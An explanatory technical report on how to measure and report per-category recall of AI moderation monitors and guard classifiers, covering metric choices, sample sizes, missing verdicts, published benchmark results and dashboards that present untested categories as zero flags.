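When recall is undefined, the `zero_division` setting in scikit-learn, a widely used Python library for machine learning, determines the result. By default, the library returns 0 and issues a warning. Developers can choose 1 or NaN ("not a number", a common code for a missing value) instead, and the library leaves NaN values out of averages.

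Suppose the monitor has a recall of 0.9 in each of its six supported categories, and the test set has no examples of the other four. The average over the ten categories is 0.54 with the default setting, 0.94 with the setting of 1, and 0.90 with NaN. NaN is the best choice, but the 0.90 covers only six categories, so the team also has to report how many categories the average includes.

The four categories can also be left out of the results without a warning. If each test message has a single category label, scikit-learn by default reports only categories that appear in the test labels or the monitor's output. An unsupported category with no test examples appears in neither, so it gets no row unless the developer lists it.

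### One dash for several results

Research papers often print a dash where a score is missing. In their category tables for LionGuard 2 and competing classifiers, Tan and colleagues use the same dash for "unsupported or zero-positive categories". Readers have to work out from the rest of the paper whether the classifier lacks a label for the category or the test had no positive examples of it.

On SimpleSafetyTests, a small English test set, the columns for hate, insults and sexual content contain only dashes because the set has no examples that map to them. But on RabakBench, every column has an F1 above zero for at least one classifier. That requires at least one correct flag, so the test set must contain examples for every column, and none of the table's 15 dashes can be due to missing examples.

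Seven of the 15 dashes are in categories for which the published mapping gives the classifier no label. For example, Google's Model Armor has no label mapped to violence or self-harm. The other eight dashes are in categories for which the classifier does have a label. Azure's violence label maps to physical violence, yet its score there is a dash. LionGuard 2 has a dash for the severe level of hate, although it has an output for that level. "Zero-positive" may also cover cases in which the classifier flagged nothing. If so, some of these dashes represent a recall of 0.

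Printing the two counts would prevent most of this confusion. An entry of "0/15" means the monitor missed every example, and "0/0" means there was no test. A note could mark the categories that have no label.

### Summarising ten categories in one number

Now suppose the test set contains 1,000 harmful messages, with 950 in the six supported categories and 50 in the other four. Recall is still 0.9 in each supported category and 0 in each unsupported one. The team could report any of these figures:

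| Summary | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled recall | 855 caught out of 1,000 | 0.855 |
| Average over all ten categories | (6 × 0.9 + 4 × 0) / 10 | 0.54 |
| Average over supported categories | (6 × 0.9) / 6 | 0.90 |
| Worst category | lowest of the ten | 0 |

Pooled recall weights each category by its share of the examples. If the test set has the same mix of harms as the platform, pooled recall estimates the share of all harmful messages that the monitor catches, which is useful for planning. But it gives a team little reason to close a gap in a rare category. Suppose the test set has 400 harassing messages and 20 privacy violations, and the monitor catches none of the privacy violations. Adding a privacy classifier with a recall of 0.9 would catch 18 more messages, while raising recall for harassment from 0.9 to 0.95 would catch 20 more. A team that judged its work by pooled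 recall would improve recall for harassment and leave the privacy gap open.

Pooled recall can also hide a missed category in large benchmarks. Harsh and colleagues had about 43,400 harmful prompts, but only 173 concerned suicide or self-harm. Qwen3Guard caught 97.7% of those. If it had caught none, its pooled recall would have dropped by only about 0.4 percentage points.

Waibl and colleagues avoid this by using 100 harmful prompts for each category, which makes pooled recall equal to the average of the categories' recall rates. A team still can't treat pooled recall as the share of harm it would catch on its own platform, where privacy violations may be far rarer than hate.

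Average recall over supported categories measures the classifier rather than the monitor's coverage, and it can rise when a team removes coverage. If five categories have a recall of 0.9 and one has 0.3, the average is 0.80. Deleting the weak category's entry from the mapping raises the average to 0.90, although the monitor now catches less.

The worst category's recall is the hardest of the four figures to improve by accident. Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CaseLaw*, call it worst-label recall and define it as

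R_min = min R_c, taken over all labels c in the evaluation.

Lu and colleagues built a moderation system for the Chinese social network Xiaohongshu (RedNote). It compares each post with a library of 40,000 labelled cases and sets the post's risk level, from safe to high, by a vote among the 16 most similar cases, leaving out any that aren't similar enough. In one experiment, the researchers kept the library the same size but made it less balanced, until the most common label had eight times as many cases as the rarest. Average F1 fell by 14.5 points, from 83.8% to 69.3%. Worst-label recall fell by 25.2 points, from 76.6% to 51.4%, so the average understated the harm to the label affected most.

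R_min, the worst-category recall, depends on which categories are evaluated. For the invented monitor, it is 0 over all ten categories but 0.9 over the six supported ones, so the team should use the monitor's list of categories, not the classifier's. R_min also doesn't reflect partial progress. If the team closes three of its four gaps with classifiers that also reach 0.9 recall, average recall over all ten categories rises from 0.54 to 0.81, but R_min is still 0.

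### Detection and attribution

Recall depends on which flags count as hits. The message about the former manager's home address violates her privacy, but the monitor flags it for harassment. In a test of the privacy category, the message is a hit for detection recall, which counts any flag, but a miss for attribution recall, which counts only privacy flags. Since every privacy flag also counts toward detection recall, attribution recall can never be higher than detection recall.

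Suppose a test has 20 privacy violations, six of which also contain a threat or an insult, and the monitor flags only those six, for harassment. Detection recall for privacy is 30% and attribution recall is 0%. If the test had instead contained 20 polite requests for somebody's address, detection recall would probably have been close to 0% too. A test for an unsupported category therefore needs examples that contain no other harm.

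Many category tables show only detection recall. Waibl and colleagues prompted general-purpose models to output 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless, then grouped these outputs and WildGuard's yes-or-no outputs by the category of the prompt. WildGuard flagged 92% of the privacy violations, but its output doesn't include a category, so its attribution recall for privacy is 0%.

A classifier that does name categories can still detect a harm without assigning it to one. LionGuard 2 has six category outputs and a separate output for "unsafe". For 10% of RabakBench's Singlish messages, the separate output was "unsafe" although no category score passed the threshold. For only 0.6%, a category score passed the threshold but the separate output was not "unsafe". A dashboard that used all seven outputs would include the 10% in its total of unsafe messages but not in any category.

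Lu and colleagues' results show how much the two measures can differ and how easy they are to confuse. Under the platform's original policy, their system gave the right risk level to 76.0% of low-risk posts, 81.0% of medium-risk posts and 90.1% of high-risk posts, an average of 82.4%. One of their charts shows 82% recall for "unsafe" posts, which is probably this average. Elsewhere they merge the three levels, so a high-risk post rated as low-risk still counts as a hit, and recall for "unsafe" posts is 94.9%. They had also tuned the system's thresholds on the posts used in that test, which may have raised the figure.

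Detection recall is the right measure for a filter that blocks every flagged message, whatever the category. Attribution recall matters when the category determines what happens next, for example if the monitor sends self-harm messages to a crisis team and fraud to investigators. It also matters for a dashboard that counts harm by category. A team should read either figure alongside the share of harmless messages that the monitor flags, because a monitor that flagged everything would have 100% detection recall.

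### How many examples a category needs

A recall figure based on a few examples can be far from the true value. If the true recall is r and the examples are independent, the chance of catching all n of them is rⁿ. The 95% lower bound is the value of r at which this chance is 5%:

r = 0.05^(1/n).

Five hits in five give a lower bound of about 0.55, so a monitor with a perfect result could still miss almost half of the harm. Twenty hits in twenty raise the bound to about 0.86. To show recall of at least 0.90, a team needs 29 hits in a row, and for 0.95 it needs 59. Small tests are also weak evidence of failure, since true recall could still be as high as 0.45 after five misses in five.

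Tan and colleagues asked native speakers of Chinese, Malay and Tamil to write at least five test cases for LionGuard 2 for each category and severity level, which is a realistic number for tests written by hand. The full set has 391 cases, and the team sensibly reported results by language rather than by category.

For a test with some misses, the Wilson interval is a common choice. If the monitor catches a share p of n examples, the 95% interval is

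(p + z²/2n ± z·√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

For 95 hits in 100, the 95% Wilson interval for recall is about 0.89 to 0.98. For 90 hits in 100, it is 0.83 to 0.94, so a five-point difference between two categories could easily be chance. The simpler textbook formula, p ± z·√(p(1 − p)/n), is unreliable when recall is near 0 or 1. For 100 hits in 100, it gives an interval of zero width, while the Wilson interval runs from 0.96 to 1.

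Finding 100 real examples of a rare harm takes a lot of work. If 15 in 1,000 messages violate someone's privacy, reviewers have to read about 6,700 random messages to find 100 violations. Teams therefore often write examples themselves or generate them with a language model, but generated examples may be easier to detect than real ones. In the benchmark by Waibl and colleagues, 20 of 24 systems did better on the generated prompts than on the others, with a median difference of 2.8 points.

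Repeating a test on the same prompts does not increase the sample size. Qwen3Guard's detection rate on the benchmark's harmful prompts barely changed over five runs, but the 95% interval is still 93.4% to 96.1% because there were only 1,100 prompts.

Rewriting the same examples adds less information than the number of prompts suggests. Waibl and colleagues also tested the systems on 8,233 disguised harmful prompts, all variants of ten basic requests. A system that recognises one variant of a request is likely to recognise others. The researchers estimate that this makes the variance of the results about 53 times as large as it would be with independent prompts, so the 8,233 prompts provide about as much information as 155 independent ones. GPT-5.2 caught 94.8% of the 8,233 prompts, with an interval from 90.1% to 99.6%. Treating every prompt as independent would have given a margin of half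 a percentage point either way. A team that turned ten privacy violations into 1,000 by rephrasing them would have the same problem.

Small samples also make the worst category look worse than it is. Suppose a monitor has a true recall of 0.9 in all ten categories, and the team tests each with 20 examples. There is a 76% chance that at least one category will score 0.80 or lower. Before spending money on the lowest-scoring category, the team should test it again with new examples.

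### Messages that get no verdict

A classifier can also fail to return a verdict on a test example. The request may time out, or a language model may stop in the middle of its answer or refuse to reply. Let U_c be the number of positives without a verdict, and let FN_c count only the examples that the classifier judged to be harmless. Researchers use three rules:

- Counting them as misses gives TP_c / (TP_c + FN_c + U_c).
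- Excluding them gives TP_c / (TP_c + FN_c).
- Counting them as harmful gives (TP_c + U_c) / (TP_c + FN_c + U_c).

Harsh and colleagues exclude errors, while Lu and colleagues count abstentions as misses. Waibl and colleagues count a prompt as flagged if the provider's own safety filter blocks it, because the provider has judged the content. They exclude written refusals, cut-off answers and answers that their software cannot read.

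The choice can matter more than the quality of the model. When Waibl and colleagues gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash 100 prompts about harm to minors, Google's filter blocked about 42 of them. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b returned no readable verdict on about 276 of the benchmark's 1,400 prompts, mostly because it wrote a refusal instead of a 1 or a 0. The three rules give these detection rates, assuming that all 276 prompts were harmful, although a few were not:

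| Rule for missing verdicts | Gemini 2.5 Flash, harm to minors | gpt-oss-20b, all harms |
|---|---|---|
| Count as misses | 55% | 46% |
| Exclude | 95% | 62% |
| Count as harmful | 97% | 71% |

Waibl and colleagues report 97% for Gemini and 62% for gpt-oss-20b, following their rules for blocks and refusals. Refusals should arguably count as harmful too. In their jailbreak and prompt-injection tests, which use disguised or manipulative prompts, gpt-oss-20b refused 27% of the harmful prompts but only 2% of the harmless ones, so a refusal was strong evidence of harm. Counting refusals as flags would cut the larger gpt-oss-120b's lead in detecting jailbreaks from 18.5 points to 11.1.

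When a monitor returns no verdict on a message, the best scoring rule depends on what the live system does with that message. If the system lets a harmful message through, the missing verdict counts as a miss. If the system blocks it, the example counts as caught, but harmless messages it blocks for the same reason must count as false alarms. A block that doesn't name a category can raise detection recall but not attribution recall.

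In Lu and colleagues' system, a post with no similar cases goes to a human reviewer. Counting that post as a miss gives the recall of the software alone, but understates the recall of the software and reviewers together. Lu and colleagues therefore define a separate measure, coverage, as the share of all posts that get an automatic decision. Any team that leaves posts without a verdict out of its recall should publish a similar figure alongside it. Waibl and colleagues consider a model unusable if it declines a fifth of its traffic, however accurate it is on the rest.

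Excluding missing verdicts can hide unsupported categories from the average recall. Suppose the invented monitor's developers replace the default zeros for privacy with empty scores, as they should. If their test code skips every message with an empty score, it will skip all 15 privacy violations in the test set. Recall for privacy then changes from 0/15 to 0/0, and with the NaN setting the category drops out of the average. To prevent this, an empty score on a known harmful example has to count as a miss for any category on the monitor's list.

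## What category-by-category tests have found

In a recent test, Llama Guard 4 caught 81.5% of the prompts about suicide and self-harm but only 12.1% of the profane ones. The low figure for profanity could mean that the model fails to recognise it, that the model has no label for it, or that the test's own labels are doubtful. Most published tables don't separate these causes, but the details of a test often help to tell them apart.

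### Fourteen guard models

Harsh and colleagues ran that test on 14 open guard models. They used 79,331 prompts, 43,393 of them harmful by the benchmark's labels, and sorted the harms into eight categories. They reduced each model's answer to "safe" or "unsafe", so the figures are detection recall. These are the results for six of the models in six of the categories:

| Model | All harms | Suicide and self-harm | Violence | Hate | Harassment | Profanity | Threats |
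|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard (4B) | 84.0% | 97.7% | 98.0% | 89.2% | 77.8% | 76.3% | 72.6% |
| EthicalEye | 60.3% | 41.6% | 18.6% | 48.3% | 89.5% | 92.3% | 44.2% |
| ShieldGemma (2B) | 45.5% | 96.0% | 69.7% | 65.0% | 16.5% | 14.4% | 34.3% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 33.3% | 81.5% | 80.7% | 32.8% | 18.6% | 12.1% | 20.5% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 24.9% | 61.3% | 36.5% | 34.1% | 22.9% | 8.6% | 11.4% |
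| MetaHateBERT | 15.8% | 4.6% | 3.6% | 20.2% | 29.0% | 20.6% | 8.5% |

Llama Guard 4 has no label for profanity and no general label for harassment. Passing a message full of swear words is therefore correct under its own definitions, but the benchmark counts it as a miss. The 12.1% is the right figure to plan with for a monitor that has a profanity category, but it doesn't show that Llama Guard 4 performs poorly on the categories it was built to detect.

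The missing labels explain this pattern better than keyword matching, which Harsh and colleagues suggest Llama Guard relies on instead of understanding meaning. They report that it missed 18.9% of the harm in "explicit" categories and 83.0% in "implicit" ones. The first figure is its average miss rate for violence and suicide, and the second matches its average for harassment, profanity and threats. But a model that relied on keywords should do well on profanity, because swear words are about the easiest thing for a keyword filter to find.

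Missing labels don't explain every failure. Llama Guard has a hate label, but it caught only 32.8% of the hateful prompts, compared with 89.2% for Qwen3Guard. MetaHateBERT, a small model that detects only hate speech, missed about 80% of the hate. Its overall recall was 15.8%, but that is an unfair measure because most of the benchmark's harms fall outside its only label.

The names of ShieldGemma's labels are a poor guide to how well it detects suicide and harassment. *TRACE* (2026) lists its four categories as sexually explicit content, dangerous content, hate and harassment. None of them is named for suicide, yet the model caught 96.0% of prompts about it, probably because "dangerous content" covers them. In *ShieldGemma 2* (2025), which presents a later model for images, Google's researchers relabelled self-harm images under their "danger" policy. ShieldGemma does have a harassment label,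 but it caught only 16.5% of harassment prompts, hardly more than the 14.4% it caught for profanity, which has no label.

High detection rates need checking too. PoliteGuard, which classifies text only by politeness, flagged 84.0% of the harassment but also more than half of the safe prompts.

### Where the benchmark's labels come from

Harsh and colleagues built their benchmark from four existing datasets, and recall depends heavily on which one a prompt came from:

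| Source | Harmful prompts | Llama Guard 4 | gpt-oss-safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 103 | 92.2% | 80.6% |
| StrongREJECT | 154 | 92.9% | 83.1% |
| BeaverTails | 11,553 | 63.1% | 36.3% |
| RealToxicityPrompts | 31,583 | 22.0% | 20.2% |

HarmBench and StrongREJECT contain requests that researchers wrote to test whether chatbots refuse. RealToxicityPrompts, which contains the openings of sentences from web pages, supplies 73% of the harmful prompts and about 85% of Llama Guard's misses, so Llama Guard's overall recall of 33% mostly reflects its performance on fragments of web text.

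Harsh and colleagues used a 0.5 cut-off on Perspective API's toxicity scores, rather than human judgment, to decide which of those fragments were harmful. Every disagreement with Perspective therefore counts as the guard's mistake. Fasching and Lelkes, in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, compared seven systems, including Perspective, on hate speech and found that the choice of system largely determines the verdict. Like Perspective, EthicalEye is a toxicity detector, which may be why it did so well on profanity and harassment. It caught 71% of the harmful prompts from RealToxicityPrompts but only 7% of those from HarmBench.

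Another problem with the scores is that Harsh and colleagues tested the guards only on prompts, but scored each type of toxicity by averaging the prompt's score with that of its continuation, the rest of the sentence. Suppose a prompt scores 0.2 for profanity and its continuation scores 0.9. The average is 0.55, so the prompt counts as harmful. If a guard passes it, the benchmark records a miss for swearing that was not in the guard's input. BeaverTails may have a similar flaw, because its annotators judged questions together with a chatbot's answers, and some of the questions may be harmless on their own.

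All 35,938 safe prompts also come from RealToxicityPrompts. The benchmark has no set of harmless questions about suicide, such as requests for a helpline number, to compare with the harmful ones. A guard that flagged every mention of suicide would get perfect recall in that category with almost no loss of precision. The benchmark therefore gives no false-alarm rate for suicide prompts to set beside ShieldGemma's 96.0%.

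Harsh and colleagues' benchmark leaves out many harms. They started with 127,341 samples and dropped 48,010 that didn't fit their eight categories, including material on terrorism, weapons, cybercrime, financial crime, privacy violations and political disinformation. The coverage they describe as complete applies only to their own list, which falls within the "safety" part of a framework from NIST, the American standards institute. Even if a guard caught every harmful prompt in the benchmark, the invented monitor's team would still not know how well it handles privacy violations or election misinformation.

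Removing some kinds of harm from a test set can also make a guard look better. *Safety-Flag* (2026) reports that ShieldGemma, which has four categories, misses most of the harms in BeaverTails. Harsh and colleagues removed several kinds of harm from BeaverTails before their test, and ShieldGemma caught 65.3% of what was left. The two tests may differ in other ways, but removing harms that a guard has no label for would raise the share it catches.

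### Three tools for images

Giakoumoglou, Schinas and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models*, tested three moderation tools on AI-generated images. They used a language model to turn news captions into harmful prompts and gave both the captions and the prompts to five image generators. Eight people then rated a sample of 1,500 images for five kinds of harm, with at least four ratings for each image. The tools were OpenAI's moderation service, Amazon's Rekognition and the image version of ShieldGemma, all with a threshold of 0.5. Each of the tools' cells below gives recall first and precision second:

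| Category | OpenAI | Rekognition | ShieldGemma | AUC for OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexually explicit | 30.4% / 98.2% | 70.7% / 64.7% | 20.1% / 10.0% | 0.92 |
| Violence and gore | 68.6% / 93.4% | 63.4% / 93.7% | 37.2% / 59.3% | 0.94 |
| Self-harm | 14.9% / 93.3% | 64.9% / 17.5% | 58.5% / 9.4% | 0.95 |
| Hate speech | 4.3% / 3.5% | 6.8% / 100% | 56.0% / 22.4% | 0.49 |
| Stereotypes | 8.2% / 5.2% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 31.7% / 9.9% | 0.47 |

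OpenAI's recall is very low for both self-harm and hate, but for different reasons. The self-harm figures are consistent with the service flagging 14 of about 94 self-harm images and one other image by mistake. Its AUC of 0.95 shows that the model could distinguish self-harm images from the others, but most self-harm images scored below the 0.5 threshold, so a lower one would have caught many more. The researchers chose that threshold. OpenAI's own true-or-false results, which use cut-offs that customers cannot see (*Test-Time Safety Alignment*, 2026), might have given a different recall.

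For hate, the AUC of 0.49 is no better than chance, so no threshold would help. OpenAI's service doesn't judge images for hate, and neither it nor ShieldGemma has a category for stereotypes. In these cases, Giakoumoglou and colleagues used the tool's highest score in any category, which shows whether it flagged the image for any reason. This is a generous way to measure recall, but OpenAI still did badly. About 16% of all the images were hateful, but only 3.5% of the images it flagged under this rule were. A monitor that used this score to report hate would probably be counting gore and nudity instead.

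ShieldGemma had a much higher recall for hate, 56.0%, but its precision implies that it also flagged about 38% of the images that weren't hateful. Rekognition flagged no images for stereotypes, so its precision for that category is undefined (0/0), though the table prints it as 0.0%.

*Test-Time Safety Alignment* uses the same rule for text. It defines the harmfulness of a response y as

h(y) = max s_c(y), taken over all of OpenAI's labels c,

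where s_c is the score for label c. A response counts as safe only if it scores low on every label. This is a cautious rule if the labels cover every harm that matters. A polite reply that gives out somebody's home address could still have a low maximum.

ShieldGemma has a label for sexual images, but its AUC on them was 0.50, the strangest result in the study. In Google's own test, the model had an F1 of 88.6% for the same kind of content. Google's test images were also AI-generated, so synthetic images can't be the whole explanation. A gap this large may come from how one of the two teams ran the model.

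The human ratings are also less certain for some categories. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement between raters (1 is perfect, 0 is chance), was above 0.80 for sexual content, violence and self-harm, but about 0.6 for hate and stereotypes. Giakoumoglou and colleagues counted images as harmful even if their average rating was "mild". When they counted mild images as safe, OpenAI's recall for self-harm rose to 19.7% and its recall for hate fell to 1.9%. This stricter definition of harm doesn't change the conclusion for either category.

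### Plain requests in eleven categories

The benchmark by Waibl and colleagues avoids some of these problems. For most categories, they wrote 30 prompts by hand, took 40 from existing datasets and generated 30 with a language model. Two of them approved every prompt, and they left out borderline cases, so the harmful prompts are plainly harmful. The best systems find nearly all of them. Of the 24 systems tested on user prompts, Qwen3Guard 8B came first with 94.9% and raised no false alarms on 300 harmless prompts.

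The results by category are less even:

| Category | Average of 24 systems | Qwen3Guard (8B) | OpenAI | Llama Guard 4 | Azure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrity and quality | 65.7% | 88.0% | 47.2% | 47.0% | 21.0% |
| Hate speech | 73.3% | 85.0% | 76.0% | 42.2% | 90.0% |
| Harmful manipulation | 74.4% | 93.0% | 38.0% | 50.0% | 26.0% |
| Privacy | 76.1% | 93.0% | 46.2% | 69.0% | 13.0% |
| Self-harm | 77.6% | 91.0% | 87.4% | 64.2% | 90.0% |
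| Cyber | 85.9% | 99.0% | 90.0% | 86.0% | 7.0% |
| Sexual content | 86.5% | 100% | 68.0% | 80.0% | 93.0% |
| Illegal activities | 86.9% | 98.0% | 84.0% | 84.0% | 29.0% |
| Physical harm | 90.1% | 98.0% | 95.0% | 87.0% | 74.0% |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats | 90.5% | 100% | 88.0% | 77.4% | 51.0% |
| Harm to minors | 90.6% | 99.0% | 95.0% | 87.2% | 88.0% |

"Integrity and quality" includes plagiarism, fake credentials and spam. Each category has 100 prompts, so most of these figures could be off by up to about nine points. Azure's figures are the least certain because Waibl and colleagues ran it only once.

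Azure's overall detection rate was 52.9%, the second-lowest of the 24 systems. But it averaged 87% in the four categories that match its labels (hate speech, sexual content, physical harm and self-harm), compared with 34% in the other seven. Its detection rate for hate speech was the second-highest of any system. A team that needs only those four categories might reasonably choose Azure despite its low overall ranking.

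OpenAI's service shows the same split. It has no label for privacy, manipulation or cheating, and these are its three weakest categories. It averaged 44% in them and 85% in the other eight. It still flagged nearly half of the privacy violations, presumably because many also involved something like stalking or hacking.

Llama Guard has a label for hate, so its weakness there looks like a failure of detection rather than a gap in coverage. It caught 42.2% of the hateful prompts in this test and 32.8% in the test of 14 guards. The two sets of prompts come largely from different sources, and their labels have different origins, so flaws in one benchmark are unlikely to explain both results.

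Waibl and colleagues define a blind spot as a category in which a system's detection rate is at least 20 points below its own overall rate. They found 30 across their tests of prompts and responses. Twelve concern integrity and quality, and seven concern manipulation. Few of the guards discussed so far have a label for either.

General-purpose language models have no list of labels, but they also have coverage gaps. Asked only whether a prompt was harmful, with no definition of harm, GPT-5.2 caught 66.6% of the self-harm prompts and Claude Haiku 4.5 caught 38.2%. Listing categories in the instruction doesn't guarantee better detection. In a separate trial, the researchers used a longer instruction that included their 11 categories. Accuracy rose by 10 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but it fell by 4 points for GPT-5.2 and slightly for two other models.

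### The same guard in two tests

Several guards took part in both text benchmarks, which makes it possible to compare their recall for the same two harms:

| Model | Self-harm, test of 14 guards | Self-harm, test of 24 systems | Hate, test of 14 guards | Hate, test of 24 systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard (4B and 8B) | 97.7% | 91.0% | 89.2% | 85.0% |
| WildGuard | 96.0% | 82.0% | 81.1% | 83.0% |
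| Llama Guard 4 | 81.5% | 64.2% | 32.8% | 42.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 61.3% | 86.5% | 34.1% | 71.2% |
| ShieldGemma (2B) | 96.0% | 36.0% | 65.0% | 3.0% |

The two tests gave roughly similar results for the first three models and very different results for the last two. Overall recall for gpt-oss-safeguard was 24.9% in Harsh and colleagues' test and 89.0% in the other. Harsh and colleagues gave the model a written policy for each category, so missing labels can't explain the low figure. The choice of texts probably explains much of it. The model caught 81% of the requests from HarmBench and 83% of those from StrongREJECT, close to its overall recall in the other test.

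ShieldGemma's drop from 96% to 36% on self-harm is far too large to be chance, even with only 173 and 100 prompts. In the test by Waibl and colleagues, the model caught about half of the prompts on physical harm and on weapons like nerve agents, but only 3% of the hate and 4% of the sexual content, although it has labels for both. ShieldGemma checks a text against a policy in its instructions, and one possible explanation is that it received only the policy on dangerous content. If so, the 3% for hate mostly reflects how the model was configured. A team could easily make the same mistake in a live monitor and not notice, because ShieldGemma would still return a verdict on every message.

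### What the tests leave out

Both text benchmarks have gaps that their category tables don't show. The second part of Waibl and colleagues' benchmark, which covers chatbot responses, omits hate speech. They explain that most hateful prompts are statements, which chatbots tend to agree with without adding anything new. For ethical reasons, they also wrote no prompts about harm to minors by hand, so a language model generated 70 of the 100 prompts in that category. The category's 90.6% average therefore depends mostly on generated text.

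Generated prompts can favour particular systems. In an early run, a small Mistral model came first by a wide margin, with a detection rate of about 97%. Another Mistral model had generated the prompts, and Waibl and colleagues suspected that the small model was responding to traces of the generator's style. After they had a different model paraphrase the prompts, the small model's rate fell to 94%, while the other systems' rates barely changed.

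Some developers adapt public tests to their model's policies. Google tested the image version of ShieldGemma partly on UnsafeBench, a public dataset with 11 types of unsafe images. According to *ShieldGemma 2*, the researchers kept only the examples that closely matched their own policies and relabelled images of sex, violence and self-harm to fit them, which removed many of the harmful examples. This fairly tests how well a model applies its own policies, but it can't reveal harms that the policies leave out.

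The form of the harm matters as much as the subject. On average, the 24 systems caught 90.5% of the plain requests about weapons of mass destruction, while several of the guards that LatchBio tested could hardly distinguish its concealed biology tasks from routine research. Waibl and colleagues didn't test conversations with several turns or AI agents that act on a user's behalf. *HINTBench* (2026) tests guards on records of agents' actions in which the danger arises without any attacker. When the guards had only part of a record, the 8B version of Qwen3Guard caught fewer than 2% of the unsafe cases, although it had led the test of plain prompts with 94.9%.

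Language is another gap, since the test of 14 guards used only English. In *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World*, Mustafa and Wu reviewed 37 benchmarks published between 2019 and 2026 and found that most are still designed for English and other widely used languages. A team in Nairobi or Dhaka may find recall figures for every category on its list but none measured in the language its users write in.

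Tests of whether a classifier names the right category are even rarer. *TRACE* evaluated 18 guard models but could test only four of them on this, because the others could not sort prompts into user-defined categories.

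## How dashboards and reports present untested categories

Managers and regulators usually learn about a monitor's results from dashboards and periodic reports rather than from tests. Suppose the invented monitor handles one million messages in a month, and its dashboard colours a category green if it has fewer than 3,000 flags and red otherwise:

| Monitor category | Flags | Average score | Status |
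|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 1,200 | 0.02 | green |
| Harassment | 4,100 | 0.05 | red |
| Violence | 900 | 0.02 | green |
| Self-harm | 300 | 0.01 | green |
| Sexual content | 2,500 | 0.04 | green |
| Illicit advice | 1,000 | 0.04 | green |
| Privacy | 0 | 0.00 | green |
| Election misinformation | 0 | 0.00 | green |
| Manipulation | 0 | 0.00 | green |
| Code-interpreter abuse | 0 | 0.00 | green |
| All categories | 10,000 | 0.018 | 9 of 10 green |

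The classifier cannot score the last four categories, so each shows a 0 and looks like a category in which no user did anything wrong. The zeros are accurate counts of flags, but a manager who wants to know how many users asked for somebody's home address will probably take the 0 as the answer.

The colours add to the problem because four of the nine green cells are for unsupported categories, which would stay green whatever users wrote. Colouring cells by the change since last month would not help, since the count for these categories is 0 every month. If the dashboard charts only the five largest categories, the unsupported ones don't appear at all.

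The total of 10,000 flags hides the gaps completely because it isn't broken down by category. If requests for home addresses rose from 50 a month to 5,000, only those that also contained something like a threat would add to the total, and the dashboard would show the increase under harassment.

The average score is also misleading, because the four default zeros pull it down from 0.030 over the six supported categories to 0.018. If the team added two more categories that the classifier cannot score, the average would fall to 0.015 and the platform would appear safer.

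The classifier produces real scores for self-harm and illicit advice, but the team has never tested its accuracy on either category. So the 300 self-harm flags could cover most of 320 cases or a small part of 6,000.

### What a zero count can rule out

A zero count can be good evidence that a harm is rare if the team knows the monitor's recall. Suppose a share p of all messages violates a category, and the monitor catches a share r of those violations and never flags a harmless message. Each message then has a probability of p·r of producing a flag. If the messages are independent, the chance of no flags in n messages is

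(1 − p·r)ⁿ ≈ e^(−n·p·r).

The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance is 5%. Since e⁻³ is about 0.05, the bound is

p ≈ 3 / (n·r).

For a month with a million messages and no flags, it gives:

| Recall | Upper bound on violations per million messages |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 6 |
| 0.05 | 60 |
| 0.01 | 300 |
| 0 | no bound |

With a recall of 0, the monitor raises no flags whatever the value of p, so a count of zero is compatible with anything from no violations to a million. Ten million messages without a flag would lower the bound from 60 per million to 6 at a recall of 0.05, but there would still be no bound at a recall of 0.

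For an untested category, the team can't calculate the bound because it doesn't know the recall, r. Even a five-example test can be enough to calculate one. If the monitor catches all five, the 95% lower bound on recall is about 0.55, which limits violations to about 5.5 per million. Each of the two bounds could be wrong 5% of the time, so the team can have about 90% confidence in this limit. But if the monitor misses every test example, recall could still be 0, and the zero count doesn't limit the violation rate.

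The formula assumes that the monitor has no false positives. If it has some, the bound still holds, because false positives make a count of zero even less likely. But they also make a long run of zeros suspicious. A classifier that wrongly flags only one harmless message in 100,000 would raise about 10 flags in a million messages, and the chance of it raising none would be about 1 in 22,000. A team that sees no flags in a million messages should therefore check whether the classifier scored the category at all before concluding that its users behaved well.

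### Missing data in software operations

Engineers who run servers face a similar problem, because a crashed server may stop sending error reports. Their tools have explicit rules for missing data, but these rules differ between tools.

Prometheus is a widely used open-source tool that collects measurements from software as time series. Its *Instrumentation* guidelines advise developers to export a default value such as 0 for any series they know may exist, because a series that appears only after the first event is hard to work with. This is good advice for counting events, since a server with no failed requests has had 0 failures. A developer who followed it for the invented monitor would start ten flag counters at 0, including one for privacy.

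The advice to export 0 is wrong for a score that no model produced. One version of *The Zen of Prometheus*, a community guide, makes an exception for such cases, telling developers to export 0 "or NaN if 0 would be misleading". The version on Prometheus' own site leaves out the exception, and it is probably the newer one because it covers a more recent feature.

The guidelines from Prometheus also recommend publishing the number of attempts alongside the number of failures. In a monitor, the equivalent is the number of messages the classifier scored for each category. Hate might then show 0 flags from 1,000,000 scored messages in a quiet month, while privacy would show 0 flags from 0 scored messages.

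Two other common tools treat missing data as a state of its own. Grafana, a dashboard and alerting tool, has a "No Data" state. According to Grafana's *No Data and Error states*, a query that runs but returns nothing triggers a separate alert by default, although users can choose to treat the result as normal. Amazon's CloudWatch has three alarm states: OK, ALARM and INSUFFICIENT_DATA. AWS's *Configuring how CloudWatch alarms treat missing data* explains that an alarm moves to INSUFFICIENT_DATA by default if all its recent data points are missing.

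These safeguards are weaker if only one of several series goes missing. Suppose the monitor publishes a separate series of scores for each category, and the self-harm scores stop arriving while the others continue:

| Tool | All series missing | One of several series missing |
|---|---|---|
| Prometheus | no alert | no alert |
| Grafana | "No Data" alert by default | changes to Normal, then leaves the screen |
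| CloudWatch | INSUFFICIENT_DATA by default | changes to OK, whatever the setting |

The CloudWatch row applies to alarms on queries that return several series. Both Grafana and CloudWatch record why the state changed, but someone who looks only at a cell's colour would see either a healthy category or no category at all.

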